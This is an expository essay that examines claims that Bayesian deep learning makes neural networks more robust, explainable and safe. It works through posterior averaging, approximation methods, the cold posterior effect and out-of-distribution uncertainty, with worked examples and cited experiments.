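# The case for Bayesian methods in robust, explainable and safe machine learning, and its limits

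## Bayesian inference, Bayesian networks and the claims made for them

Bayesian inference is a way of learning from data by assigning probabilities to several hypotheses and updating them in light of the data. Its central rule, Bayes's theorem, goes back to an essay by Thomas Bayes published in 1763, after his death. Bayesian deep learning applies the rule to neural networks, the large adjustable functions behind most current systems for recognizing images and producing text. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each of several labels. The output depends on many numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training so that the network's outputs fit a collection of examples.

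Ordinary training gives a neural network a single setting of its weights, whereas a Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over settings. Researchers who favor this change have claimed that it makes networks more robust, easier to explain, safer, and able to learn from less data. Related work includes a separate claim about explanation for causal Bayesian networks, which have a similar name but are a kind of graph. Judging these claims takes a little mathematics.

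### From one network to an average over many

Write w for a setting of the weights and D for the training data. Before any data arrive, each setting has a prior probability, p(w). The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability of the observed data if that setting is the true one. Bayes's theorem combines them into the posterior, the probability of each setting after the data:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

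The term p(D) is the same for every w and only makes the probabilities add up to one, so two settings can be compared by their likelihood times prior. A setting has a relatively high posterior probability if it made the observed labels probable and was not too implausible to begin with.

To predict the label y of a new input x, one then averages the predictions of every setting, each weighted by its posterior probability:

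p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Statisticians call this Bayesian model averaging. In *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Andrew Gordon Wilson (2019) rightly calls the formula "not a controversial equation", since it follows from the sum and product rules of probability.

Ordinary training uses most of the same ingredients. The loss it minimizes is typically the negative logarithm of a likelihood, and the usual penalty on large weights is the negative logarithm of a prior. Minimizing their sum therefore finds the peak of the posterior, a single setting ŵ. Ordinary training then predicts with p(y | x, ŵ) and ignores the rest of the posterior. For Wilson, the distinguishing property of a Bayesian method is "marginalization instead of optimization", where marginalizing means summing or integrating over w. On this view, adding a prior to ordinary training does not make it Bayesian.

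The effect of averaging depends on how concentrated the posterior is. If nearly all the probability is close to ŵ, the average and the single prediction are nearly the same, so there is little reason to compute the average. Wilson argues for averaging in neural networks because their posteriors are more spread out. A network may have 30 million weights, far more than the data can determine. He cites Garipov and colleagues (2018), who found large valleys of weight settings that all fit well but make meaningfully different predictions on test data.

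### A worked example

Suppose that after training only three models remain in the running, and that the new input is a photograph that might show a cat. (A real posterior covers a continuum of settings, but three are enough to do the arithmetic by hand.)

| Model | Posterior probability | Probability of "cat" | Entropy of that prediction, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
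| C | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Average prediction | | 0.695 | 0.89 |

The average is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.695. Ordinary training would keep only model A, the most probable of the three, and give a probability of 0.99. Anyone acting on that figure would treat the matter as settled, even though the average implies a 30.5% chance that the animal is something else.

The last column gives the entropy, which measures how uncertain the answer is. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), which is one bit at even odds and zero at certainty. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty, about 0.89 bits.

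That total has two sources. Each model's own prediction for the photograph is somewhat uncertain, and the posterior-weighted average of the three entropies is 0.43 bits. This is the aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the outcome. It would remain even if we knew which model was right, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it. The other 0.46 bits are the epistemic uncertainty, which arises because the models' predictions differ and we do not know which model is right. More data could reduce it. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the same calculation in general form, with the epistemic part equal to the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions.

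If all three models instead gave 0.695, the average would still be 0.695 and the total uncertainty would still be 0.89 bits, but all of it would be aleatoric, so finding out which model is right would not reduce it. The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is useful because a single confidence figure cannot distinguish this case from the previous one.

Suppose someone checks the photograph and finds that it does not show a cat. Bayes's theorem multiplies each model's probability by the probability of "not a cat" under that model (0.01 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.9 for C), then rescales the results to add up to one. Model A, previously the most probable, drops from 0.5 to under 0.02, while B rises to 0.39 and C to 0.59. For another photograph just like this one, the averaged probability of "cat" falls to 0.31. If the photograph had shown a cat, A would have risen to 0.71 and the averaged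 probability of "cat" to 0.86, and the epistemic uncertainty would have fallen from 0.46 bits to 0.25.

In that more favorable case, the aleatoric part changes too, falling from 0.43 to 0.32, although data supposedly cannot reduce it. It falls because the calculation averages over models, and the data have changed how much each model counts. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modeling convention, because the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the class of models and the inputs one allows. For example, blur in a photograph is noise to a model that receives only that photograph. If a second picture from another angle is allowed, some of that noise counts as epistemic, because the second picture could reduce it.

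### Ways to approximate the posterior

The average over three models can be worked out by hand, but nobody can compute the integral exactly for millions of weights. Researchers have spent about three decades developing substitutes, five of which matter most here.

- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws weight settings from the posterior by simulating a ball that rolls, with random pushes, over a landscape whose low ground is the region of high probability. Run for long enough, it yields a sample as accurate as one likes. Researchers use it as a reference for cheaper methods, because it costs too much for most other purposes.
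- In variational inference one picks a simple family of distributions, usually a separate bell curve for each weight, and adjusts it until it lies as close as possible to the posterior. With separate bell curves this doubles the number of quantities to learn, since each weight now needs a center and a width.
- For the Laplace approximation one trains the network in the ordinary way, measures how sharply the loss curves around ŵ, and fits a bell curve of matching width there. One can do this to a finished network, and people often do it for the last layer only.
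- Dropout is a training trick that switches off units of the network at random. Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave it on at prediction time, run the same input through many times, and read the uncertainty from the spread of the answers.
- A deep ensemble consists of several networks, commonly five, that one trains separately from different random starts. Its prediction is the average of theirs.

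The posterior of a large network has many separate peaks. In normal use, variational inference, the Laplace approximation and dropout describe the neighborhood of one peak. An ensemble reaches several peaks, but with only one point at each. Gillis and Trappenberg credit this wider reach for ensembles consistently beating the approximate Bayesian methods in benchmarks.

Missing even a small peak can cause large errors. In the cat example, dropping model C, which had only a fifth of the probability, raises the average from 0.695 to 0.84 and lowers the epistemic uncertainty from 0.46 bits to 0.21, less than half of what it should be.

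Whether ensembles count as Bayesian is disputed, and the answer matters because they are usually the strongest baseline. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced them in 2017 as an alternative to Bayesian methods. Wilson argues that they are Bayesian, because ordinary training approximates the integral with one point, while an ensemble uses several well-placed points and so approximates the same average better. That seems a fair description of what an ensemble achieves, except that its members are weighted equally, whatever their posterior probabilities. In the cat example, equal weights give 0.56, whereas weighting by posterior probability gives 0.695.

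### Three things called "Bayesian"

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables whose arrows never form a cycle, and it encodes which variables are probabilistically independent given others. It is different from the inference over a neural network's weights discussed so far. *A Brief Introduction to Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks* (Murphy, 1998) works through the standard example, which has four yes-or-no variables: whether the sky is cloudy (C), the sprinkler is on (S), it is raining (R), and the grass is wet (W). Arrows run from C to S and R, and from S and R to W. The lack of an arrow from C to W encodes the assumption that once we know about the sprinkler and the rain, the clouds have no further bearing on the grass. The joint probability of all four variables is then the product of four probabilities: that of a cloudy sky, that of the sprinkler given the sky, that of rain given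 the sky, and that of wet grass given both sprinkler and rain.

The pieces require one, two, two and four numbers, or nine in total, compared with fifteen for an unrestricted table. Bayes's rule then gives the probability of any variable given observations of any others. In Murphy's version, if the grass is wet, the probability that it rained is 0.71 and the probability that the sprinkler was on is 0.43. Learning that it did rain lowers the sprinkler's probability to 0.19, because the rain already accounts for the wet grass.

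Bayesian networks get their name from the use of Bayes's rule at this last stage. Murphy states that the name implies no commitment to Bayesian statistics, and that people commonly estimate the numbers in the tables by counting, without any prior or posterior.

A causal Bayesian network is a Bayesian network whose arrows are taken to run from direct causes to their effects. Given further assumptions, such as the causal Markov condition, it also predicts what happens when someone intervenes to set a variable. Independences alone don't determine these predictions. For example, an arrow from a disease to its symptom fits their joint probabilities perfectly, but so does an arrow from symptom to disease with the probability tables recomputed. If the arrows are causal, only the second graph implies that suppressing the symptom could cure the patient.

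In *Bayesianism and Causality, or, Why I Am Only a Half-Bayesian* (2001), the computer scientist Judea Pearl pointed out that we cannot infer from the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases that curing the symptoms would not cure the disease. Probability describes a situation under fixed conditions, and an intervention changes the conditions. Pearl had done as much as anyone to develop Bayesian networks, and he still held that prior knowledge belongs in the analysis. He called himself a half-Bayesian because he no longer believed that the language of probability could express all of that knowledge, such as the fact that "mud does not cause rain."

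So Bayesian inference, Bayesian networks and causal graphs do not entail one another. A posterior over 30 million weights contains no arrow from rain to grass. One can estimate the probabilities in a Bayesian network by counting, without Bayesian inference, and the network can have its independences exactly right while every arrow is causally wrong. A person can also draw a causal graph from expert knowledge and put a distribution only over its variables. The three can be combined, but each has to be supplied separately. For example, a statistician can compute a posterior over the entries in the sprinkler tables, or over which graph is correct.

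Some claims made for Bayesian methods go further than the methods justify. Murphy's tutorial says the most important advantage of directed graphs is that an arrow from A to B can be read as indicating that A "causes" B, but this reading holds only if there are causal grounds for drawing the arrow. Claims about inference over weights have a similar problem. In *Building Reliable AI*, an interview published by the German research center Helmholtz Munich in 2024, the Bayesian deep learning researcher Vincent Fortuin says that such systems will "provide transparent explanations for their decisions". He adds that the posterior over parameters gives insight into which features matter and how they relate. That is true of the sprinkler tables and of a regression with one coefficient per named feature. In a large neural network, however, a single weight does not usually stand for a nameable feature,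 and the claim seems to have been carried over from models whose parameters have meanings.

### What the proponents claim

*Position* (Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest recent statement of the case. In it, 25 researchers, including Fortuin and Wilson, argue that large-scale AI needs Bayesian deep learning. They make four claims.

The main claim concerns uncertainty. A network with a distribution over its weights can signal low confidence when an input is ambiguous or unlike its training data, and a system can then defer to a human expert. The paper's example is two chat assistants that, in January 2024, very confidently gave wrong answers to a question about a molecule. They had been given the molecule's text code, which was that of sulfuric acid and could easily be looked up on Wikipedia. According to the paper, Bayesian methods can also help with fluent falsehoods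 from language models and with adversarial inputs, which are slightly altered on purpose to make a model err.

Another claim is that Bayesian methods need less data. A prior supplies existing knowledge, so the model has less to learn from examples, and averaging over plausible parameter values reduces the risk of overfitting a small sample. Knowing where the model is uncertain also helps in choosing which examples to label.

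The claim about adaptability rests on Bayes's theorem, which allows the posterior after one batch of data to serve as the prior for the next. A system could in principle keep what it learned from old tasks while adjusting to new ones, whereas an ordinary network is trained on the assumption that the patterns in its data will not change.

The last claim joins resistance to misspecification with interpretability, though the two are not obviously related. A model is misspecified when no hypothesis under consideration is true, or when the likelihood misdescribes the data. According to the paper, averaging over different model structures reduces the damage from any one wrong structure and leads to "more reliable and interpretable predictions". The argument for reliability is easy to follow, but the argument for interpretability is thin. The paper concedes in its next paragraph that interpreting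 parameters "may seem less crucial" when an enormous network merely approximates some unknown function. The paper calls for research on the question, which is a more modest position than Fortuin's in the interview.

Papamarkou and colleagues also acknowledge obstacles. Exact inference typically requires too much computation, and good priors over millions of weights are hard to specify. They list as an open question whether any scalable Bayesian method can outperform deep ensembles, and they acknowledge that non-Bayesian methods typically do better on standard image benchmarks, which measure only predictive performance.

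Wilson's earlier statement was narrower. It promised better accuracy and better calibration, meaning that claims made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and included little about safety or explanation. The wider promises had appeared by the time of *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023), which presented the approach as a response to overconfidence, lack of interpretability and vulnerability to adversarial attacks, and described it as "often viewed as a pathway toward trustworthy AI". Some of the same people have since narrowed part of the case. *Position* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026) concedes that the usefulness of Bayesian methods inside language models is unclear and argues for using them in the software that directs such models.

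### The argument in four premises

The claims differ, but the reasoning behind them mostly has the same form.

1. Averaging over models by posterior probability is the optimal way to predict, if the assumptions behind it hold.
2. The approximations that people can afford come close enough to the true average.
3. The resulting epistemic uncertainty rises on inputs that the training data do not settle.
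4. Uncertainty that behaves in this way delivers the promised property, whether robustness, explanation, safety or efficiency.

The cat example shows that averaging is optimal over many similar situations, provided the posterior probabilities are right. A forecast's score here is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, so lower is better. With correct posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the animal is a cat in 69.5% of such situations. The averaged forecast then scores 0.89 bits on average, and no other forecast does better. Model A's forecast of 0.99 averages 2.04 bits, because it scores 6.6 bits whenever the animal is not a cat. Averaging still does worse than A when A happens to be the true model, in which case A scores 0.08 bits on average and the averaged forecast scores 0.54.

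Bayesian posteriors deserve trust only if the prior and the likelihood are sound and the true hypothesis is among those considered, with a prior above zero. This last condition is called realizability. Wilson himself points out that Bayesian model averaging assumes that one hypothesis is correct and combines several only because the data have not yet shown which one. If the truth is a combination of hypotheses, the average may get worse as data accumulate, because the posterior concentrates on one of them.

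Gillis and Trappenberg report that comparisons with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo confirm that approximations needing less compute often differ substantially from the reference posterior. Wilson replies that one needs only a good estimate of the averaged prediction, which does not require an accurate approximation of the posterior. This is a reasonable argument for the prediction, but it helps less with the uncertainty, which depends on how much the included models disagree, as the example with the missing model C showed.

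Wilson expects uncertainty to rise in the right places because more functions remain consistent with the observations as one moves away from the data. But the posterior probability of those functions also depends on the prior. If the most probable ones all continue in the same way beyond the data, their predictions will be similar there and the epistemic term will stay low, however strange the input. Uncertainty away from the data therefore depends on which functions have high prior probability, and choosing a prior over network weights determines that only indirectly.

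In their papers, proponents give the least attention to how an uncertainty estimate would produce each promised property, which is probably where the four properties differ most. A high uncertainty estimate can be a reason to refer a scan to a radiologist, but it does not correct or explain the model's diagnosis.

The methods may work even if a premise in the argument for them is weak. Deep ensembles, for example, were introduced without a Bayesian derivation and still did well, so experimental evidence has to be weighed separately from the argument. The claim for causal Bayesian networks uses none of these premises. It depends on whether the network's arrows are correct and whether knowing them amounts to an explanation.

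## Whether a posterior measures what a network does not know

The promised benefits of Bayesian neural networks all depend on the posterior being a sound measure of what the network does not know. Part of the case for this is a theorem that averaging over the posterior is the best way to predict. Its short proof shows which assumptions matter.

### The optimality theorem

Suppose the true weights w* come from the prior p(w), the training data D from the likelihood p(D | w*), and the label y of a new input x from p(y | x, w*). A forecaster sees D and x and assigns a probability q(y) to each possible label. The penalty is the log loss, −log q(y), for the label that occurs.

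The forecaster does not know w*. Given D and x, the probability of label y is therefore the average of p(y | x, w) over the posterior, which is the prediction of Bayesian model averaging. Call it p(y). The expected loss of a forecast q is then

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

The first term on the right does not depend on q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. Because the logarithm is concave, Σ p(y) log [q(y)/p(y)] is at most log Σ q(y) = log 1 = 0. The divergence is zero only if q = p. So for every D and x, any forecast other than the posterior average has a higher expected loss.

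The proof requires a prior that matches the process that generated the truth, a correct likelihood and an exact posterior. If these assumptions hold, the average is optimal even for an input x unlike anything in the training data, although the prediction there comes mostly from the prior.

A poor prior does limited damage if the true hypothesis is among those being averaged. If its prior probability is π, the averaged forecasts give the whole data set a probability p(D) of at least π times its probability under the true hypothesis, because p(D) is a sum over hypotheses of prior times likelihood. Taking logarithms, the total log loss of the averaged forecasts exceeds that of the true hypothesis by at most −log₂ π bits, however long the sequence. This bound is about 2.3 bits for a prior of 0.2 and about 30 bits for a prior of one in a billion. With continuous weights, no single setting has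 positive probability, and the extra loss depends on how much prior probability lies near good settings.

If the true hypothesis is missing from the list, no such protection exists. The three models in the cat example give a certain kind of photograph a probability of 0.99, 0.6 and 0.1 of showing a cat. Suppose the true frequency is 0.4, and someone checks 50 such photographs and finds 20 cats. Starting from probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three models, Bayes's theorem favors the second over the third by about 150,000 to 1 and gives the first a negligible probability. The epistemic uncertainty is practically zero, yet the prediction is 0.6 and the true frequency is 0.4. The posterior correctly identifies which of the three models fits best, but it doesn't measure whether they were the right ones to consider.

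### A prior on weights as a belief about functions

The usual prior for a neural network gives each weight an independent Gaussian (bell curve) distribution with mean zero. This is hard to defend as anybody's belief, because people have beliefs about functions rather than weights. A doctor can have an opinion about how fast a risk rises with age, but not about one weight in the third layer, whose effect depends on all the others.

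Counting settings is also misleading, because many settings give the same function. Most modern networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling the weights going into such a unit and halving those coming out doesn't change the network's output. A function's prior probability therefore depends partly on how many settings produce it.

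Sampling from a prior shows which functions it favors. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), Wenzel, Roth and colleagues sampled weights for ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, from a prior with a variance of 1 for each weight. They ran the sampled networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A typical sample gave high probability to the same few classes whatever the photograph, though over 100 samples the ten classes came out about equally often. Someone who held this prior as a belief would be nearly certain that almost all photographs show the same few kinds of thing, but would have no idea which kinds.

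Where there are training data, they can override a bad prior. Wilson has also argued that a network's architecture supplies much of the structure that bell-curve priors lack. Both points are reasonable for inputs similar to the training examples, but they help less with unfamiliar inputs, where the posterior depends mostly on the prior.

### Cold posteriors

Wenzel and colleagues' paper is better known for a different result. One can sharpen or flatten a posterior with a temperature T:

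p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. A lower temperature sharpens it, as if each training example counted 1/T times, with the prior sharpened to match. As T approaches zero, only the most probable settings remain. In the cat example, lowering T to 0.1 raises the first model's share from 50% to 99.4% and the averaged probability of "cat" from 0.695 to 0.988. Cooling removes most of the epistemic uncertainty, which was the reason for averaging.

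If the assumptions of the theorem hold, no temperature does better on average than T = 1. Wenzel and colleagues found that lower temperatures did much better. They sampled weights with a variant of gradient descent that adds random noise to each step, so that the weights keep moving through the posterior. On CIFAR-10, the average of their sampled networks classified 88.2% of test images correctly at T = 1, against 92.22% for one network trained in the ordinary way. Temperatures below 0.1 improved accuracy, log loss and calibration, and even at T = 0.0001 the average beat the single network. On IMDB, a set of film reviews to be classified as positive or negative, the best temperatures lay between about 0.01 and 0.2. Many earlier papers had also used temperatures below 1, some of them by accident. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published work in which Bayesian deep learning performed well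 at T = 1.

At least one assumption had to be wrong, and they checked the sampling first. On artificial data generated from the prior, where the theorem applies, T = 1 was best, and their sampler agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. These networks had only ten units per layer, so the test doesn't rule out sampling problems in larger ones. They also estimated that even an infinite number of samples at T = 1 would do worse than a cold posterior. That left the likelihood and the prior as possible causes.

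The likelihood is suspect because of data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each image. A likelihood that counts each image once arguably undercounts this evidence, and cooling makes up for it. When Wenzel and colleagues turned augmentation off and replaced a second technique that distorts the likelihood, the best accuracy was 87.8% at T ≈ 0.02, compared with 87.1% at T = 1, and the log losses were practically equal. They called the experiment slightly inconclusive, but it looks like fairly good evidence that augmentation caused much of the effect on images. Augmentation cannot explain the effect on the film reviews, where they used none.

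In 2020, Laurence Aitchison proposed another explanation, that benchmark data are cleaner than the likelihood implies because their makers left out ambiguous images. If an image is included only when several labelers independently agree, the probability of its label is roughly the single-labeler probability raised to the power of the number of labelers. Omitting that exponent is much like setting the temperature too high. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), this curation explains only part of the effect.

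These explanations do not exclude one another. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reports that each of the three factors in its title can produce the cold posterior effect on its own. Wenzel and colleagues had found signs that the prior was at fault. Deeper and wider networks needed lower temperatures, and no choice of variance for the prior's bell curves removed the effect. In work that forms a chapter of the thesis *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), Zhang, Wu and colleagues proved that misspecification produces the effect only if the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning that it fits even the training data less well than it could. This would unify the other explanations, since a likelihood that undercounts the evidence and a prior that pulls toward bad functions can both cause underfitting.

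Some Bayesians, including Wilson and Pavel Izmailov, see no problem with cold posteriors. They argued in 2020 that a cold posterior is the ordinary posterior of a model with a different likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues reply that this is wrong. One difficulty is that probabilities raised to a power no longer add up to one. Squaring 0.6 and 0.4 gives a total of 0.52, while squaring 0.99 and 0.01 gives 0.98. The probabilities must therefore be rescaled by an amount that depends on the network's weights, and this changes which weights the data favor.

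Even if cooling is a legitimate repair, nobody can derive the right temperature from the labeling process of a real data set, so in practice people pick the one that predicts best on held-out examples. The width of the posterior, and with it the epistemic uncertainty, then becomes a setting to tune, and tuning it on familiar data doesn't test how it behaves on unfamiliar data.

### What the posterior looks like when sampled at great expense

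If the sampler in these experiments was faulty, the argument about temperature was about the wrong distribution. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), including Wilson, tried to get as close to the true posterior as possible, however much computation it took. They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 of Google's TPU chips, using all the training data at every step. Most earlier samplers had estimated each step from a small batch, which biases the result.

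For CIFAR-10 they used a version of ResNet-20 adapted to have a proper likelihood, trained on 40,960 images without augmentation. They ran three separate chains, in which each sample took about 70,000 small steps and roughly an hour. They discarded the first 50 samples of each chain and kept 240, which gave 720 networks in all.

| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Same top label as the reference | Average difference in predicted probabilities |
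|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Variational inference, separate bell curves | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

For Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the last two columns compare one chain with the other two combined, so they show roughly the best match one could expect. The last column uses the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for completely different ones.

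The sampled posterior was the most accurate of the four, and clearly more accurate than a single network. This supports averaging, but in a restricted setting. Without augmentation, the ordinary network lost much of its usual accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues' ordinary network, trained on augmented images, reached 92.22%, more than the sampled posterior reached here. Samplers that need less computation also came within half a point of the sampled posterior.

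The deep ensemble came closer to the reference than variational inference did, which supports Wilson's view that ensembles approximate the Bayesian average. But the ensemble still chose a different label from the reference for about one image in twelve, while chains of the same sampler differed from each other on one in seventeen.

Izmailov and colleagues disagree with the earlier paper about temperature. At T = 1, their networks beat both ordinary training and deep ensembles. On the film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log loss of any temperature they tried. They also reran Wenzel and colleagues' code for images and saw no cold posterior effect once they turned augmentation off, so they call the effect largely an artifact of augmentation. This is convincing for images, but it can't explain the disagreement on the film reviews, which involved no augmentation. The prior may explain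 it, since Wenzel and colleagues gave each weight a variance of 1, while Izmailov and colleagues used 1/40, chosen by validation. However, Izmailov and colleagues also found that a wide range of variances worked well, which counts against this explanation.

They also found the shape of the prior unimportant. On the film reviews, priors shaped as bell curves, mixtures of bell curves and a heavier-tailed alternative gave accuracies of 86.6%, 86.3% and 86.9% respectively. They conclude that the architecture matters more than the prior over weights. This is encouraging for prediction on familiar inputs, which is what the comparison measured.

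It is harder to establish whether the samples represent the posterior. If three chains explore the same distribution, their pooled samples should vary little more than the samples within each chain. By this test, the chains agreed on about 91% of the predicted probabilities for CIFAR-10 and 98% for the film reviews. They disagreed badly on some individual weights, so they were sampling different regions of weight space, though these regions mostly led to similar predictions. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that a large part of the posterior could always lie where no chain has reached.

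### What cheaper approximations leave out

Methods that need less computation have a well-known flaw: they can understate uncertainty in gaps between data. Suppose a network was trained on data from patients aged 20 to 30 and 60 to 70. Its uncertainty should be larger at 45, where many different curves could join the two groups. Foong, Burt and colleagues proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) that common approximations cannot represent this increase in a ReLU network with one hidden layer.

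However the network is trained, dropout cannot make its output more uncertain at 45 than at both 25 and 65. The output is a weighted sum of hidden units, and dropout switches each unit on or off independently. The variance of the output is therefore a sum of one term per unit, each proportional to the square of that unit's activation. A ReLU activation is zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line, so its square is a convex function of the input. A sum of convex functions is convex, so the variance at the midpoint cannot exceed the larger of the variances at the two ends.

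Foong and colleagues proved a similar limit for variational inference with a separate bell curve for each weight, along certain lines through the space of inputs. In their examples, exact inference showed the extra uncertainty in the gap. The limits disappear in principle in deeper networks, because some settings of the approximation produce uncertainty of the right shape, but variational inference often failed to find those settings in their experiments.

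This result is a strong argument against using dropout or simple variational inference to detect where data is missing. In shallow networks, more training or tuning cannot fix the problem, because the limit is on what these methods can represent.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is exact in the long run, but variational inference, which has no such guarantee, can still give more reliable uncertainty. In *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Sheinkman and Wade (2025) trained networks of various sizes on noisy samples of a simple curve. With 1,000 or more units of an older S-shaped type, variational inference ignored the data and returned the prior. With ReLUs it did better, and its uncertainty was more reliable than that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, whose intervals were so narrow on stretches of the curve with no training data that they contained almost none of the true values.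 Sheinkman and Wade suggest that their chains may have explored the posterior poorly. If so, the chains they had the computing time to run were too short to benefit from the long-run guarantee.

A further test of an approximation is whether it updates as Bayes's theorem requires. Learning from one batch of data and then another should give the same posterior as learning from both at once. The expected value of the next prediction, before the new data are seen, should also equal the current prediction. In the cat example, one more photograph changed the averaged probability of "cat" from 0.695 to either 0.863 or 0.311, depending on what it showed. Weighted by their probabilities, 0.695 and 0.305, these two values average to 0.695. Pituk and colleagues found in 2025 that approximate Bayesian neural networks can fail properties of this kind. Papamarkou and colleagues cite this result in their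 2026 paper as one reason to put Bayesian updating elsewhere in an AI system. The result also weakens the claim that such networks can keep learning by using each posterior as the next prior, since errors may build up with each update.

Many comparisons between approximations are also less reliable than they appear. In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained four methods 50 times each on six regression data sets, with between 10 and 2,000 training examples. They scored the predicted distributions with a standard measure that rewards both accuracy and well-judged uncertainty. For single networks and deep ensembles that learned to output their own noise level, scores sometimes varied much more between runs at intermediate data sizes, even though more data would be expected to make them more alike. In the worst case, a single network predicting bicycle rentals in Seoul,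 the typical error of a score from one run was 93.6% of the average score, and only 5.9% of runs came within 10% of that average.

Dropout and variational inference mostly gave steadier scores, apart from two extreme results for variational inference on a protein data set. That does not make them better, since a method can give consistently mediocre scores. Steadiness still matters because papers often report a single run, and Zhan and colleagues show that on small data sets such a run can land far from the method's average. A small gap between two methods in a table of single runs may therefore mean little. The instability shrank considerably when Zhan and colleagues changed the training objective for the noise level, so at least part of it comes from how people train these networks rather than from averaging.

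### Uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs

An ordinary ReLU network becomes more confident the further an input lies from the data. The network is piecewise linear, so as the input moves away in a fixed direction, the score for a class eventually grows in proportion to the distance d, say as 0.5d. The logistic function, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), turns this score into a probability, which is 0.993 at d = 10 and approaches 1 as d increases.

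Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020), proved that a bell-curve posterior puts a ceiling on this confidence, even if it covers only the last layer. The weights are now uncertain, so the score has a standard deviation, and this also grows in proportion to the distance, say as sd. A standard approximation for the averaged probability is

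σ( 0.5d / √(1 + πs²d²/8) )

For large d, the distance cancels and the probability approaches σ(0.5 / (s√(π/8))). With s = 0.5, the probability stays below about 0.83 however far away the input is, so the network never makes a nearly certain prediction.

The theorem is useful because it covers a method that takes little compute and can be added to a finished network. It does not establish that uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs. In the example, the averaged probability is 0.62 at d = 1 and 0.82 at d = 10, so confidence still grows with distance, but towards a limit below certainty. That limit depends on s, and with s = 0.1 it is above 0.999, which gives no practical protection. The theorem also concerns inputs very far away, while an unfamiliar photograph may lie among the familiar ones in the space of pixel values.

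In *On Out-of-Distribution Detection with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), Francesco D'Angelo and Christian Henning asked whether exact inference would do better. As a Bayesian neural network becomes infinitely wide, its prior over functions approaches a Gaussian process, for which one can compute the posterior exactly. A Gaussian process is defined by a kernel, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two inputs are related. The network's architecture determines this kernel. D'Angelo and Henning found that the kernels of common architectures give uncertainty that does not reflect where the data lie. Their results for finite networks were consistent with this.

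A much simpler model shows how exact inference can have this result. Suppose the prior contains only straight lines through the origin, with slope variance 1, and we have one observation at x = 10, with noise variance 1. The posterior variance of the line at x is x²/101, which is 0.99 at the observation, 0.25 at x = 5, where there are no data, and zero at the origin. With a different prior, under which values at distant inputs are unrelated, the variance is 0.5 at the observation and returns to 1 far away. Both calculations are exact, but only in the second does the variance rise with distance from the observation in both directions, because under its prior the observation gives no information about distant values.

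The third premise of the Bayesian argument, that epistemic uncertainty rises on inputs the data do not settle, is true by definition if "settle" means "settle given the prior". It does not hold in general if the unsettled inputs are those unlike the training examples, because the posterior here describes labels given inputs and does not represent how common an input is.

D'Angelo and Henning add that a prior that fixed this might not be desirable, because of a trade-off with generalization. A network generalizes by making confident predictions for inputs it has not seen, so a prior that produced doubt about everything new would make it useless on new examples of familiar things. A useful prior would produce doubt about some kinds of new input and confidence about others, but independent bell curves over weights do not encode that distinction.

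The expensive samples from Izmailov and colleagues fit this picture. They tested whether networks trained on CIFAR-10 were less confident on images from elsewhere. The score is the chance that a random foreign image gets lower confidence than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. For photographs of house numbers, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 0.88 and the deep ensemble 0.85. A non-Bayesian method designed for the purpose, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes, scored 0.99. On photographs from a similar collection with different classes, the figures were closer, at 0.86, 0.85 and 0.88. The posterior does carry information about unfamiliarity, and slightly more than an ensemble does. For detecting a plainly foreign image, however, measuring distance directly worked far better. (On corrupted versions of familiar images, the same posterior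 was less accurate than a deep ensemble.)

### How much of the uncertainty is epistemic

The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on modeling choices, as Gillis and Trappenberg emphasize, and the prior is one of them. Izmailov and colleagues found that, for some test images, some of their sampled networks gave the true label a probability near 1 while others gave it a probability near 0. They suggest that a wide prior on weights favors very confident networks, and that the training data do not correct this because a large network can fit them perfectly. The average prediction can still be well calibrated, since averaging confident networks that disagree gives a moderate probability.

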